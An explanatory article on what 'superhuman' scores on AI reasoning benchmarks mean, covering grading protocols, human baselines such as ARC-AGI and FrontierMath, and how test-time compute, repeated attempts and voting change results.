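# Superhuman scores on reasoning benchmarks, and how test-time compute and hardware affect them

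## Scores, reasoning models and the computation spent on an answer

A reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, meant to test reasoning more than recall. The problems may come from mathematics contests, graduate science, programming or abstract puzzles. Researchers publish the share of problems an AI model got right, often next to a human baseline, which is the result people achieved on the same benchmark. A model is "superhuman" on a benchmark when it scores above a stated human baseline under stated conditions. That is a much smaller claim than saying the model is generally superintelligent, which would mean that it greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive domain.

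A percentage score depends on the evaluation protocol as well as the model. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the group behind MathArena, a mathematics testing project, defines a benchmark as a set of samples paired with such a protocol. Evaluators decide how to word the question, how long the model may work on it, how many answers it may give and what counts as matching the correct answer.

### One problem, from prompt to percentage

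The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME, is a contest for strong high-school students in the United States, and evaluators of AI models use its problems constantly. The first problem of 2025 concerns numbers written in unfamiliar bases. The task is to add up every whole-number base b above 9 in which the number written "17" divides the number written "97". In base b, "17" stands for b + 7 and "97" for 9b + 7. The worked solution in Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems/Problem 1* rests on one rearrangement:

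(9b + 7) / (b + 7) = 9 − 56 / (b + 7)

The left side is a whole number only if b + 7 divides 56. Since b is above 9, b + 7 is above 16, and the only divisors of 56 that large are 28 and 56. So b is 21 or 49, and the answer is 70.

A model gets this problem as text inside a prompt. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean language model, prints the prompt used for this exact problem. It consists of the problem and instructions to work step by step and finish with a line in a set form, with the final answer in a box. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, the units of text a language model reads and writes. OpenAI estimates that a token averages about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word.

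The model then writes its response one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. The model runs again on the text with that token added. Because of the randomness, the same model can solve a problem on one run and miss it on the next. Each token requires another pass through the network, so a long response takes more computation than a short one.

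Suppose the response is a page of algebra followed by a box containing 70. The grader, a program, reads only the box. The official answer to the base problem is "070", because AIME answers have three digits, so a program that compared character by character would mark "70" wrong. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes a parser that turns the boxed text into a mathematical expression, so that two ways of writing the same fraction count as equal. A second language model separately judges whether the answer matches the official one, and a person checks any case where the parser and the model disagree. By contrast, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks itself, gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format, so a few older models scored below the 25% that random guessing would earn on a four-option test.

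Grading only the final answer is cheap, but it doesn't show how the model got there. A model that tried bases one after another and happened to stop at the right point would get the same mark as one that found the rearrangement. Contests that require proofs avoid this problem because graders have to follow the whole argument, but expert graders are slow and expensive.

One run through the contest would give a noisy result, so Balunovic and colleagues collect four responses to each problem. The year's two AIME papers have 30 problems between them, so the score is the share of 120 answers that are correct. It estimates how often a single attempt succeeds, which evaluators call "pass@1". They calculate the score's variance as p(1 − p)/N, where p is the share correct and N is the number of answers. For a model with 108 correct answers out of 120, p is 0.9, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 /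 120), or about 0.027, and a 95% confidence interval extends about five percentage points either side of the score. A lead of two or three points over another model or over people on one year's AIME therefore means little. The formula also treats four answers to one problem as answers to four different problems, so it probably understates the uncertainty about how the model would do on a similar contest.

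Evaluators call the software around a model during a test a harness. It manages the model's memory, tools and number of attempts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides it into two parts. The evaluation harness assigns the tasks, records what happens and grades the results. The agent harness lets the model act, for instance by running the code it writes and returning the output so that it can correct its mistakes and continue. The base problem needs almost no agent harness, while a programming task with dozens of steps needs an extensive one. Anthropic points out that a test of an "agent" therefore measures the harness and the model working together. SWE-bench Verified tests models on fixing real software bugs, and according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, changing only the harness moves the score by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking,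 a Chinese model.

### Reasoning models and effort settings

Most of the models discussed below are reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. On the base problem, those steps might include a false start, then the rearrangement, then a check that 28 divides 196 (97 in base 21). Older models would also write out steps if the prompt told them to, but they lacked this training. OpenAI trained its o1 model with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training process makes the kinds of text that led to success more likely. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that o1 learned in this way to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and switch approach when one was failing.

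Users usually do not see the raw intermediate text, but they pay for it. OpenAI's developer guide gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem, and the company bills them at the same rate as the visible answer. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $50 per million output tokens for that 2026 OpenAI model. At that price, a 20,000-token response costs $1, even if the visible answer is only "70".

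Users can influence this length, but not fix it, through an effort setting. OpenAI's settings run from "none" to "max", though few models accept all of them, and Anthropic's run from "low" to "max". Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting as a behavioural signal rather than a strict token budget: at low effort a model will still reason about a sufficiently hard problem, but less than at a higher setting. Two models set to "high" may therefore use very different numbers of tokens, as may the same model on different problems.

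A budget, by contrast, is a limit on the tokens, money, time or attempts allowed for a task. The simplest is a cap on output tokens. If a model reaches the cap while still reasoning, the response can end before any answer appears. The user still pays for the tokens, and a benchmark grader has no answer to mark. This happens in practice, and Balunovic and colleagues check suspiciously short responses for it. Epoch AI found that the open model gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to run properly on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, but several companies that host the model allow fewer. A low score from one of those hosts would have been due more to the cap than to the model's ability.

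Current tests can use a substantial amount of computation. Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing firm, ran GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort on its Intelligence Index, a mixed collection of benchmarks. Each task cost an average of $6.24 and took an average of 19.2 minutes.

### Training compute and test-time compute

A model requires computation at two stages. Training compute is used to set the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Training takes an enormous amount of computation, but it is done once and every later answer benefits. Test-time compute is the computation the trained model uses to answer a problem. The parameters no longer change at this stage, and each new problem requires more computation. The amount grows with the length of the reasoning and the number of attempts.

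For years the main way to raise a language model's scores was to train a bigger model on more data. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1 and released an early version, o1-preview, to ChatGPT users. The announcement included two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME, one showing that it rose with the amount of reinforcement learning and the other that it rose with the computation o1 spent on answering. The idea of spending more computation on an answer was older. Chess programs have always played better with more time to search, and researchers had already raised language models' scores by drawing many answers to a question and taking the most common one. OpenAI had trained o1 to use extra computation within a single answer, by reasoning at greater length.

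Both charts have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each step multiplies the computation. A steady climb on such a chart means that more test-time compute raises the score, but that each further gain of the same size needs several times the computation the model was already using.

One model can therefore have many scores. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% when it gave one answer to each problem. The same model reached 93% when OpenAI generated 1,000 answers to each problem and ranked them with a scoring function it had trained. The gain came entirely from making extra attempts and selecting among them.

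### What a claim of superhuman performance must state

To assess a claim that a model beats people, readers need to know the tasks, the people, the test procedure and the budget.

OpenAI wrote in its o1 announcement that the model placed among the top 500 students in the United States on the 2024 AIME, a national mathematics contest. The comparison is strained because the model and the students worked under different procedures and budgets. Under the rules in Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems*, students have three hours for 15 questions and may use scratch paper, rulers and compasses but no calculator. They submit one answer per problem. OpenAI based the top-500 placing on an average of 13.9 problems out of 15 (93%), which o1 achieved with a thousand attempts per problem and a trained scoring function. With one answer per problem, o1 averaged 11.1, and OpenAI did not claim a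 national placing for that score. The announcement gives the number of attempts but not the cost or the number of tokens, so a reader cannot tell how much money or computation the placing required.

Balunovic and colleagues make a claim that holds up better. They report that GPT-5 and two xAI models outperform the top 1% of human participants on the 2025 AIME and on HMMT, a harder high-school tournament. Each model gave four independent answers per problem, and its score was their average, with no voting or selection of the best answer. The models ran at their developers' recommended settings. One pass through a contest cost $4.83 on average for GPT-5 and $0.18 for xAI's Grok 4 Fast. Someone might still object to the choice of tasks or people, but the claim specifies both, along with the procedure and the budget. Some evaluators now include the procedure and the budget in the result. Artificial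 Analysis (2026), for example, reports a programming score for GPT-6 Astra as its score in Codex, OpenAI's programming harness, at maximum effort and $7.09 per task.

In its other human comparison, OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer GPQA Diamond and found that o1 did better. It added that this did not mean o1 was more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only that it was better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve.

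The tasks behind such claims have become much harder since 2019, when language models passed the human baseline on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tests with questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers wrote harder tests, and models caught up with those too. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) collected 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to present their models. Models from at least one of the three companies had reached 80% on 27 of them, and 23 of the other 25 dated from 2024 or 2025. But progress was uneven. Soon after o1 outscored the PhDs, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* reported only modest scores for it on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recounts that the official judges at the 2025 International Mathematical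 Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' work. By May 2026, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*, GPT-5.5 had a nearly perfect result on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Epoch AI concluded that the familiar kind of reasoning benchmark, with text-only questions that are easy to grade and that experts can solve in a few hours, was obsolete. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, instead uses interactive puzzles in which the player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules by acting.

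## Which humans a model is compared with

Human scores on ARC-AGI-1, the first benchmark in the series that includes ARC-AGI-3, run from under 50% to almost 100%, depending on who took the test and how the researchers counted. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns one grid into the other. The solver must find the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that two people who tried ARC-AGI-1's hidden competition tasks scored 97% and 98%. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 64.2% for crowd workers, who do small online jobs for pay, on the 400 tasks of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set.

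In late 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% on another hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks. This is far above the average crowd worker's score and clearly below the scores of both early testers, though the comparison is rough because the sets differ somewhat in difficulty. Whether o3 was superhuman on ARC-AGI-1 therefore depends on which people it is compared with.

### From crowd workers to champions

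Crowd workers are cheap and easy to recruit in large numbers. LeGris and colleagues recruited 946 for the evaluation set and gave each five randomly chosen tasks, so about ten people tried each task. A third of the participants solved everything they attempted and a sixth solved nothing, so the average covers people who differed widely in ability, or perhaps in effort. About a quarter of the participants left before finishing. LeGris and colleagues simulated results for the missing tasks and got an average of 55.9% when they treated them as failures and 68.9% when they treated them as successes. They consider both extremes unrealistic, but a model that scored 60% would be above the human average under the first assumption and below it under the second.

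Other researchers use small groups of ordinary adults. SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday physical and social situations, including trick questions. Its paper, *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, gives a baseline of 83.7% from nine people without specialist knowledge. The best model on the late-2025 leaderboard, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 76.4%. If the nine individual scores had a standard deviation of ten points, the standard error of their average would be 10/√9, or 3.3 points, and with so few people a 95% confidence interval would run from about 76% to 91%. Nine participants were enough to show that o1-preview, at 41.7%, was far behind, but they are too few to show whether people or a model did better when the scores are close.

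*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), proposes a more definite standard. It recommends comparing a model with a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education (a high-school degree in the United States). They would do the same tasks as the model, with the same instructions, response format and tools. For each of ten faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning, evaluators would report the percentage of the sample that the model outperforms. The education requirement is a compromise between sampling the whole population and testing knowledge that people usually acquire through school.

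This would be a large improvement on nine volunteers for tasks that most adults can attempt. It would work badly for research mathematics, where nearly everyone in a representative sample would score zero. A model that solved a few problems would reach the 99th percentile while being much weaker than a mathematician. Burnell and colleagues accept that even a representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability. They also considered requiring the model to match the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. The best score depends heavily on who took part and tends to rise as the sample grows.

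At the far end are champions. Deep Blue's opponent in chess was Garry Kasparov, and nobody had to ask whether he was a good enough player. Researchers who train programs on old Atari console games have usually chosen a much weaker opponent. They report a normalised score:

(program's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

A result of 100% means the program matched the human. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, objected that the human in this formula was close to a beginner. They applied the same formula to the world records for 58 of the games, and the median was about 4,400%.

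Suppose random play in a game earns 100 points, the usual human baseline is 1,100 and the world record is 44,100. A program that earns 2,100 points has a normalised score of 200% against the usual baseline, but 2,000/44,000, or about 4.5%, against the record. The real results for Rainbow, one of the strongest programs of the time, were very similar. Its median normalised score was about 200% against the usual baseline and 4.2% against the world records, and it beat the record in only two games.

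The record baseline is also biased, but in favour of people. A world record is the best game anyone has ever registered, after any amount of practice, whereas Toromanoff and colleagues average a program's score over 100 consecutive games. Rainbow had learned to play most of the games, as the beginner baseline shows, but comparing it with the records shows how much it could still improve. "Superhuman" was a poor description of Rainbow because the best players would have beaten it easily in almost every game.

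### Averages, percentiles and pooled groups

After choosing the people, researchers must reduce many human results to one number. They usually use the mean, but a few extreme values can dominate it. The mean Atari record is about 99,300% of the usual baseline, more than twenty times the median.

A percentile is more informative than an average because it places the model among individual people, but estimating it well requires many more people. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) adapts a detective board game into a benchmark of 37 questions across eleven cases. The solver reads the evidence one location at a time and answers the questions again after each. Five computer science undergraduates at University College London provided the human baseline. On a scale from 0 to 3, their overall scores ranged from 0.89 to 1.80, with a mean of 1.43 and a standard deviation of about 0.31.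 GPT-5 scored 2.10, about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. If human scores are normally distributed, that corresponds to the 98th percentile, which matches Leelawat and Griffin's estimate.

The paper gives a 95% interval for GPT-5 from the 86th percentile to the 100th, allowing for the small samples of people and questions and for variation between runs of the model. For the older GPT-4.1, which scored almost the same as the average student, the estimate is the 53rd percentile and the interval runs from 0 to 91. These estimates also depend heavily on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve. Without it, the data show that GPT-5 outscored all five students, which a model at only the 55th percentile would do about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The size of GPT-5's lead makes so low a position unlikely, but five people are too few to justify a figure as precise as the 98th percentile.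 At best, that figure is GPT-5's percentile among UCL computer science students.

Pooling several people's results greatly raises the human score. Suppose nine people try every benchmark task, and each has a 30% chance of solving any task, independently of the others. The chance that nobody solves a task is 0.7⁹, or about 4%. The chance that exactly one person does is 9 × 0.3 × 0.7⁸, or about 16%. About 96% of the tasks are therefore solved by at least one person, and about 80% by at least two, although each person scores only about 30%.

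Real people tend to find the same tasks hard, so their results are not independent. If all nine solved the same 30% of tasks, the pooled score would also be 30%. Actual groups fall between independence and complete overlap. In the crowd-worker study of ARC-AGI-1, ten or so people tried each task, and at least one of them solved it for 98.8% of the tasks, while the average score was 64.2%. LeGris and colleagues label the pooled figure "human best", but no individual achieved it, since nobody was given more than five of the tasks.

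ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor, pools human results by design. Chollet and colleagues tested candidate tasks on 407 members of the public and kept a task only if at least two of them solved some part of it within their first two attempts. The pooled human score is therefore 100%, but the averages were lower. Participants solved 62% of the test grids they attempted across all the candidate tasks. On the tasks that were kept, 66% of attempts succeeded, or 75% if each task counts equally. A model that scored 80% would beat these averages but fall 20 points short of the pooled human score.

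The two-person rule is a sensible check that people can find the official answer, and it removes puzzles that only their author understands. But it provides little information about how hard the benchmark is for one person. If the designers applied it to the imaginary tasks above, they would discard about a fifth of them and call the rest 100% solvable, yet a new person would still score 30% on average. The testers' recorded average on the remaining tasks would be a little higher, at about 35%, because the rule is more likely to keep tasks on which they happened to do well.

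Whether AI outperforms people in recent forecasting competitions depends on the statistic used. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus with bots built on language models. A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935), but four of the ten professionals finished above every bot on the individual leaderboard. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times).

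Pooling did not always help here. A team of all 274 bots did far worse against the professionals than the team of ten, by 12.08 points per question. A team forecast combines its members' opinions, so weak forecasters can make it worse. When a puzzle counts as solved if anyone solves it, adding people cannot lower the score.

### The FrontierMath contest

FrontierMath is a benchmark of 300 mathematics questions, ranging from upper-undergraduate level to problems that Fields Medal winners find challenging. No one person knows all the areas it covers, so it is unclear what an expert baseline would be. In 2025 its creator, Epoch AI, held a contest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to find out how well people would do. About forty people competed in eight teams of four or five. They were either exceptional undergraduates or people with graduate training in a relevant field.

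Each team had four and a half hours for 23 questions. Seven were general questions that a strong undergraduate could attempt, and the other sixteen covered topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. Epoch AI picked questions that needed less background or suited the participants' knowledge, to compare reasoning more than breadth of learning. Contestants could search the internet and write code but could not use generative AI or consult anyone outside the team. Harder questions earned more points, and teams got a bonus for each subject in which they solved at least one question. The top three teams won $1,000, $800 and $400, and everyone else received $150.

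The model in the comparison was OpenAI's o4-mini at medium effort, then the best model on FrontierMath. It solved 22% of the questions (five) and the average team solved 19% (between four and five), a difference of less than one question. The teams' scores ranged from about 13% to 26% (about six questions). Together, the eight teams solved 35% (eight questions). The model solved no question that all eight teams had missed.

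Epoch AI thought neither human figure was quite fair. None of the teams had an expert in all four advanced subjects, so the average probably understates what a balanced team could do. In the pooled figure, people had up to eight attempts at a question, while o4-mini had one. Epoch AI estimated human performance on the contest questions at about 20–30%, between the two figures.

To estimate a human baseline for the whole benchmark, Epoch AI then had to correct for difficulty, because research-level questions made up 70% of the contest but 40% of FrontierMath. Reweighting the results by difficulty raised the team average to about 30% and the pooled score to 52%, and Epoch AI suggested a baseline of 30–50%. It had doubts about this method because the same reweighting gives o4-mini about 37% on the full benchmark, but the model actually scored 19%. The easier contest questions were probably easier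 than others at their level. If that inflated the human estimate as much as the model's, a baseline of 30–50% is too high.

Epoch AI expected models to pass that range clearly by the end of 2025, but it took slightly longer. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the best score was 40% at the end of 2025, inside the range, and 94% by September 2026. The later score is far above even the pooled and reweighted figure of 52%, so models now beat the human baseline whether it is the average team or the combined teams. People might do much better with weeks for each problem, though, and mathematicians had to solve the problems to write them. Epoch AI dropped a 24th contest question because one of the contestants turned out to be its author. If a baseline counted every problem that any living person had solved, it would be close to 100%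 on any benchmark with a correct answer key.

### Time, tools, pay, practice and attempts

The same people can produce different baselines under different conditions. In the ARC-AGI-1 study, crowd workers solved 47.8% of the evaluation tasks on their first attempt, 60.2% within two attempts and 64.2% within three. They learned after each attempt whether they were right. A model that scored 55% with a single attempt would look superhuman compared with the workers' first attempts, but it would fall below their two-attempt score. A fair comparison gives both sides the same number of attempts and the same feedback.

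Pay matters because people who are bored or poorly paid may not try very hard. LeGris and colleagues paid $10 for a session that averaged 29 minutes, or about $21 an hour, with a possible $1 bonus. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues paid $115–150 for 90 minutes and another $5 for each solved task. That is generous, but paying per solution in a fixed session may have encouraged participants to abandon hard puzzles for easier ones. The researchers counted any task that a participant viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt, so each puzzle that someone skipped after a short look lowered the average. Leelawat and Griffin avoided this problem by paying their students the London Living Wage for their time and doubling the payment for the highest scorer on each case.

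Practice is harder to equalise. The crowd workers did one tutorial puzzle and a short quiz before they began, and the students playing detective had one practice case. An Atari record holder may have played one game for years. A language model may have trained on thousands of similar problems. Its human equivalent would be someone who had prepared for the test for a long time, much more like a mathematics contestant than a crowd worker.

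The tools allowed and the question format can also change the result. FrontierMath contestants had the internet and a programming language, while the AIME students whom OpenAI compared with o1 could not use even a calculator. In a multiple-choice test, picking the one correct option is easier than identifying every correct option. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has a multiple-choice test on troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% on an early version that asked for a single option. When SecureBio asked the models to identify all the correct options, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. The easier format hid this difference between the models, and it would have inflated either model's score relative to people who took the harder format.

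Time limits affect machines as well as people. Researchers usually stopped Atari programs after 30 minutes, whereas the record holders had played for hours. In some easy games a good program never loses, so its score grows with the time allowed. But the time limit does not explain why the program Rainbow was so far behind the records. In a stricter test by Toromanoff and colleagues, removing the limit raised Rainbow's median score only from 2.61% to 2.83% of the record, and the number of records it beat from one to three. For reasoning models, the question of equal time is connected to the question of equal cost.

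### The 2023 critique, and what researchers should report

Several of these problems are old. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined the human baselines of two benchmarks for natural language understanding (NLU): SuperGLUE, the ten-task successor to GLUE, and SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. The best systems beat the human baseline on six of the SuperGLUE tasks and on both versions of SQuAD.

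On almost all the SuperGLUE tasks, people answered only a sample of the questions that the systems answered, in the worst case 3% of the test. Human scores were also calculated differently across tasks. Most used a majority vote among several people, one averaged individual scores, and the first version of SQuAD took one person's answer as the human prediction and marked it against the others' answers. Where researchers disclosed pay, it ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. They often didn't report who the participants were or what training they had received. Declerck and colleagues also found mistakes in the official answers. One answer key marked "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. A person who answered sensibly would lose a mark there, but a system could gain it by picking up on a quirk of the data.

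Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence for superhuman performance in language, but also that they could not show that people were still better. This conclusion is more outdated than their criticisms of method, because the systems they studied were mostly specialists with extra training for each task. The ChatGPT of early 2023 did much worse than people on several of the same tasks, but general models have since far surpassed it. They also argued that a system should be able to explain its answers before it is called superhuman. In mathematics, models' olympiad proofs now largely provide such explanations, although most benchmarks still grade only the final answer.

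Pay has improved in the better studies, and Chollet and colleagues guard against bad answer keys by having at least two people solve each task independently. The complaint about different test sets still holds, since the FrontierMath contestants saw 23 questions out of 300, with a different mix of difficulty. The complaint about mixed statistics also still holds. The 97% and 98% for ARC-AGI-1 are the scores of two individuals, while the 100% for ARC-AGI-2 is the share of tasks a panel could solve, so a reader comparing them could wrongly conclude that people find the newer benchmark easier.

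Declerck and colleagues recommended that researchers train and motivate their participants properly, describe them, explain how they calculated the human score and publish the individual answers. A newer standard turns some of this advice into a checklist. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote it for the reports that companies publish with new models, and in particular for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its items on baselines apply equally well to reasoning benchmarks:

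- how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the researchers recruited them
- their scores, with a measure of uncertainty, and any differences between the human test and the model's test
- how much time they had and how much they used, which tools they could use and what incentive they had to do well

Under STREAM, the details of a human baseline must appear in the model report itself, even if another organisation ran the study. If there is no human baseline, the company should explain why and offer another reference point, such as thresholds set by a panel of experts. McCaslin and colleagues accept comparison with a stronger model in some cases, but warn that if models are judged only against each other, readers may not notice that all of them have become dangerous. They also note that a weak human baseline can make a model seem more dangerous than it is. STREAM covers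 only the quality of the reporting, so a company could satisfy every item with a poor sample if it described the sample honestly.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to three of the most detailed model reports available, all from spring 2025, before the standard was published. The report for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other published studies, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the others. The comparison was still uneven on SecureBio's virology test, because the experts had taken a harder version in which they had to find every correct option, while Gemini only had to pick one.

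## How more computation at answer time raises a score

Extra computation can be used for one longer response, several separate attempts, a round of criticism and revision, or a team of agents that read one another's work. Each method can raise a score a great deal, but can also lower it. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) therefore uses "scaling" for any relation between performance and compute budget, whether or not performance improves as the budget grows.

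### One longer chain of reasoning

In a long response, a reasoning model can use each result in later steps. On the AIME problem about number bases, listing the divisors of 56 helps only after the rearrangement that produces the 56. This is serial computation, in which steps must run in order because each depends on an earlier one. In parallel computation, the pieces can run at the same time, as with ten separate attempts at one problem. Ten attempts on ten machines take only as long as the slowest attempt, but none of them can build on what another has found.

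*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that some problems cannot be solved faster by doing more work in parallel. To simulate bodies that attract one another, for example, a computer needs their positions at one moment before it can calculate their positions at the next. The paper conjectures that the same is true of answering mathematical questions. Its arguments concern the hardest cases of each problem, so many practical cases may still have parallel shortcuts, and an approximate answer may be good enough.

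In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 36-billion-parameter model on competitive programming. They tested it on 456 difficult contest problems and counted a program as correct only if it passed every test. As training went on, the model's responses grew longer, and its accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of their average length. OpenAI's charts for o1 show similar curves.

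Each point on that line is a later version of the model, so the trend combines the effects of longer reasoning and more training. Training clearly mattered on its own, because a version that was first trained to judge whether programs were correct reached about 38%, while the standard version levelled off at about 33% with a similar average response length of 70,000 tokens.

The researchers could not simply keep training the model to reason for longer. In a standard language model, each new token draws on all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the length of the response. When responses averaged about 100,000 tokens, one training step took around four hours on 256 A100 chips.

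More reasoning can also make answers worse. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) controlled the length of reasoning in two open models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, at budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. If a model began to finish early, the software added "Wait" to make it continue. On 60 AIME problems, the DeepSeek model's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000. On GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate science questions, its accuracy peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% with 16,000. On another mathematics benchmark, the best length depended on difficulty, with accuracy peaking at about 1,500 tokens for the easiest problems and about 8,000 for the hardest.

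On one counting problem, the DeepSeek model had the right answer, 220, after 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 tokens it had changed the answer to 198, on the grounds that it must have overcounted. Zhou and colleagues report that beyond about 7,000 tokens, changes from right to wrong outnumbered changes from wrong to right. But their counts are hard to reconcile with the scores. From 12,000 tokens on, they list 79 answers that became wrong and 24 that became right, a net loss of 55 on a set of 60 problems, while the score fell by the equivalent of about half a problem.

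The accuracy curves are better evidence, but the declines they show are small. Both models are small and old by current standards, and the software forced them to continue when they would have stopped. The study gives good reason not to use one fixed reasoning length for every problem. It is weak evidence that a current model, which largely sets its own reasoning length, would get worse after 12,000 tokens.

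### Several independent attempts

The simplest parallel method is to run the model several times on the same problem. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is correct, is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 40% with 10 attempts, 92% with 50 and 99.4% with 100. The same arithmetic is why the group of nine people in the discussion of pooled human scores looked so much better than its individual members.

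Each attempt adds less than the one before, because it helps only if all the earlier ones failed. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, give the gain from one more attempt after k as p(1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With p at 5%, the second attempt adds 4.75 percentage points and the fifty-first adds 0.4. Harder problems need far more attempts. A 99% chance of at least one success takes 90 attempts if p is 5% and 919 if p is 0.5%, and it is impossible if p is zero.

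The problems in a benchmark have many different values of p, which slows the rise of average coverage. Suppose a model has a 9% chance on half the problems and a 1% chance on the other half. Its average score on a single attempt is 5%. With 50 attempts, coverage is 99% on the easier half and 39.5% on the harder half, or 69% on average. Putting the average p of 5% into the formula would give 92%. The formula overestimates because many of the extra attempts go to easier problems that the model has already solved. In an extreme example from Zhao and Ren, a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Its coverage stays at 50% for any number of attempts, although the average p of 50% would predict 75% with two. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) avoids this error by calculating coverage for each problem before averaging.

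The difference becomes very large when a benchmark has many problems that the model rarely solves. On a single problem with p at 5%, every 14 or so extra attempts halve the chance of having no correct answer. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) let p vary between problems according to a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of problems without a correct attempt then falls roughly as k^(−α), where a smaller α means more problems that the model almost never solves. Halving that share takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, or four times as many if α is 0.5 and sixteen times as many if α is 0.25. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) concludes that once the easy problems have been solved, further progress within a practical budget has to come from more computation on each answer.

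### Selecting the attempt to submit

A model that has made fifty attempts usually has to submit one of them. The probability of success is then a product, which Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, use to find out where models lose correct answers:

final success = coverage × chance of selecting a correct attempt when there is one

If a model produces at least one correct attempt on 90% of problems and selects a correct one in 80% of those cases, it scores 72%. More attempts raise the first percentage but can lower the second, because there are also more wrong answers to choose from.

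Voting is the cheapest way to select. Take a question with two possible answers and three attempts, each correct with probability p. The vote is right if all three attempts are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each of three independent attempts is correct with probability 0.6, a majority vote is correct with probability 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, which is better than a single attempt. If each attempt is correct with probability 0.4, the vote does worse than a single attempt, because its probability of being correct falls to 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352. More votes strengthen both effects, and with 25 attempts the probabilities are about 0.85 and 0.15.

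When a problem has many possible answers, the correct one can win a vote without a majority. If 30% of attempts give the correct answer and no single wrong answer accounts for more than 10%, a large vote will almost certainly choose correctly. But if 40% of attempts give the same wrong answer, adding attempts makes the vote more certain to choose that answer, even as coverage on the same problem approaches 100%.

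Bay and Yearick measured the gap between coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, and the score from voting. They used published data from a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had made 256 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Coverage reached 88%, but voting levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts, so it found the correct answer in about half of the cases where one was available. The model got more than half its attempts right on only 20% of the problems. Voting did better than that because the wrong answers were scattered, which let a correct answer win with less than half the votes. A stronger model would score higher, but for any model a vote converges on the most common answer, and more attempts don't help when that answer is wrong.

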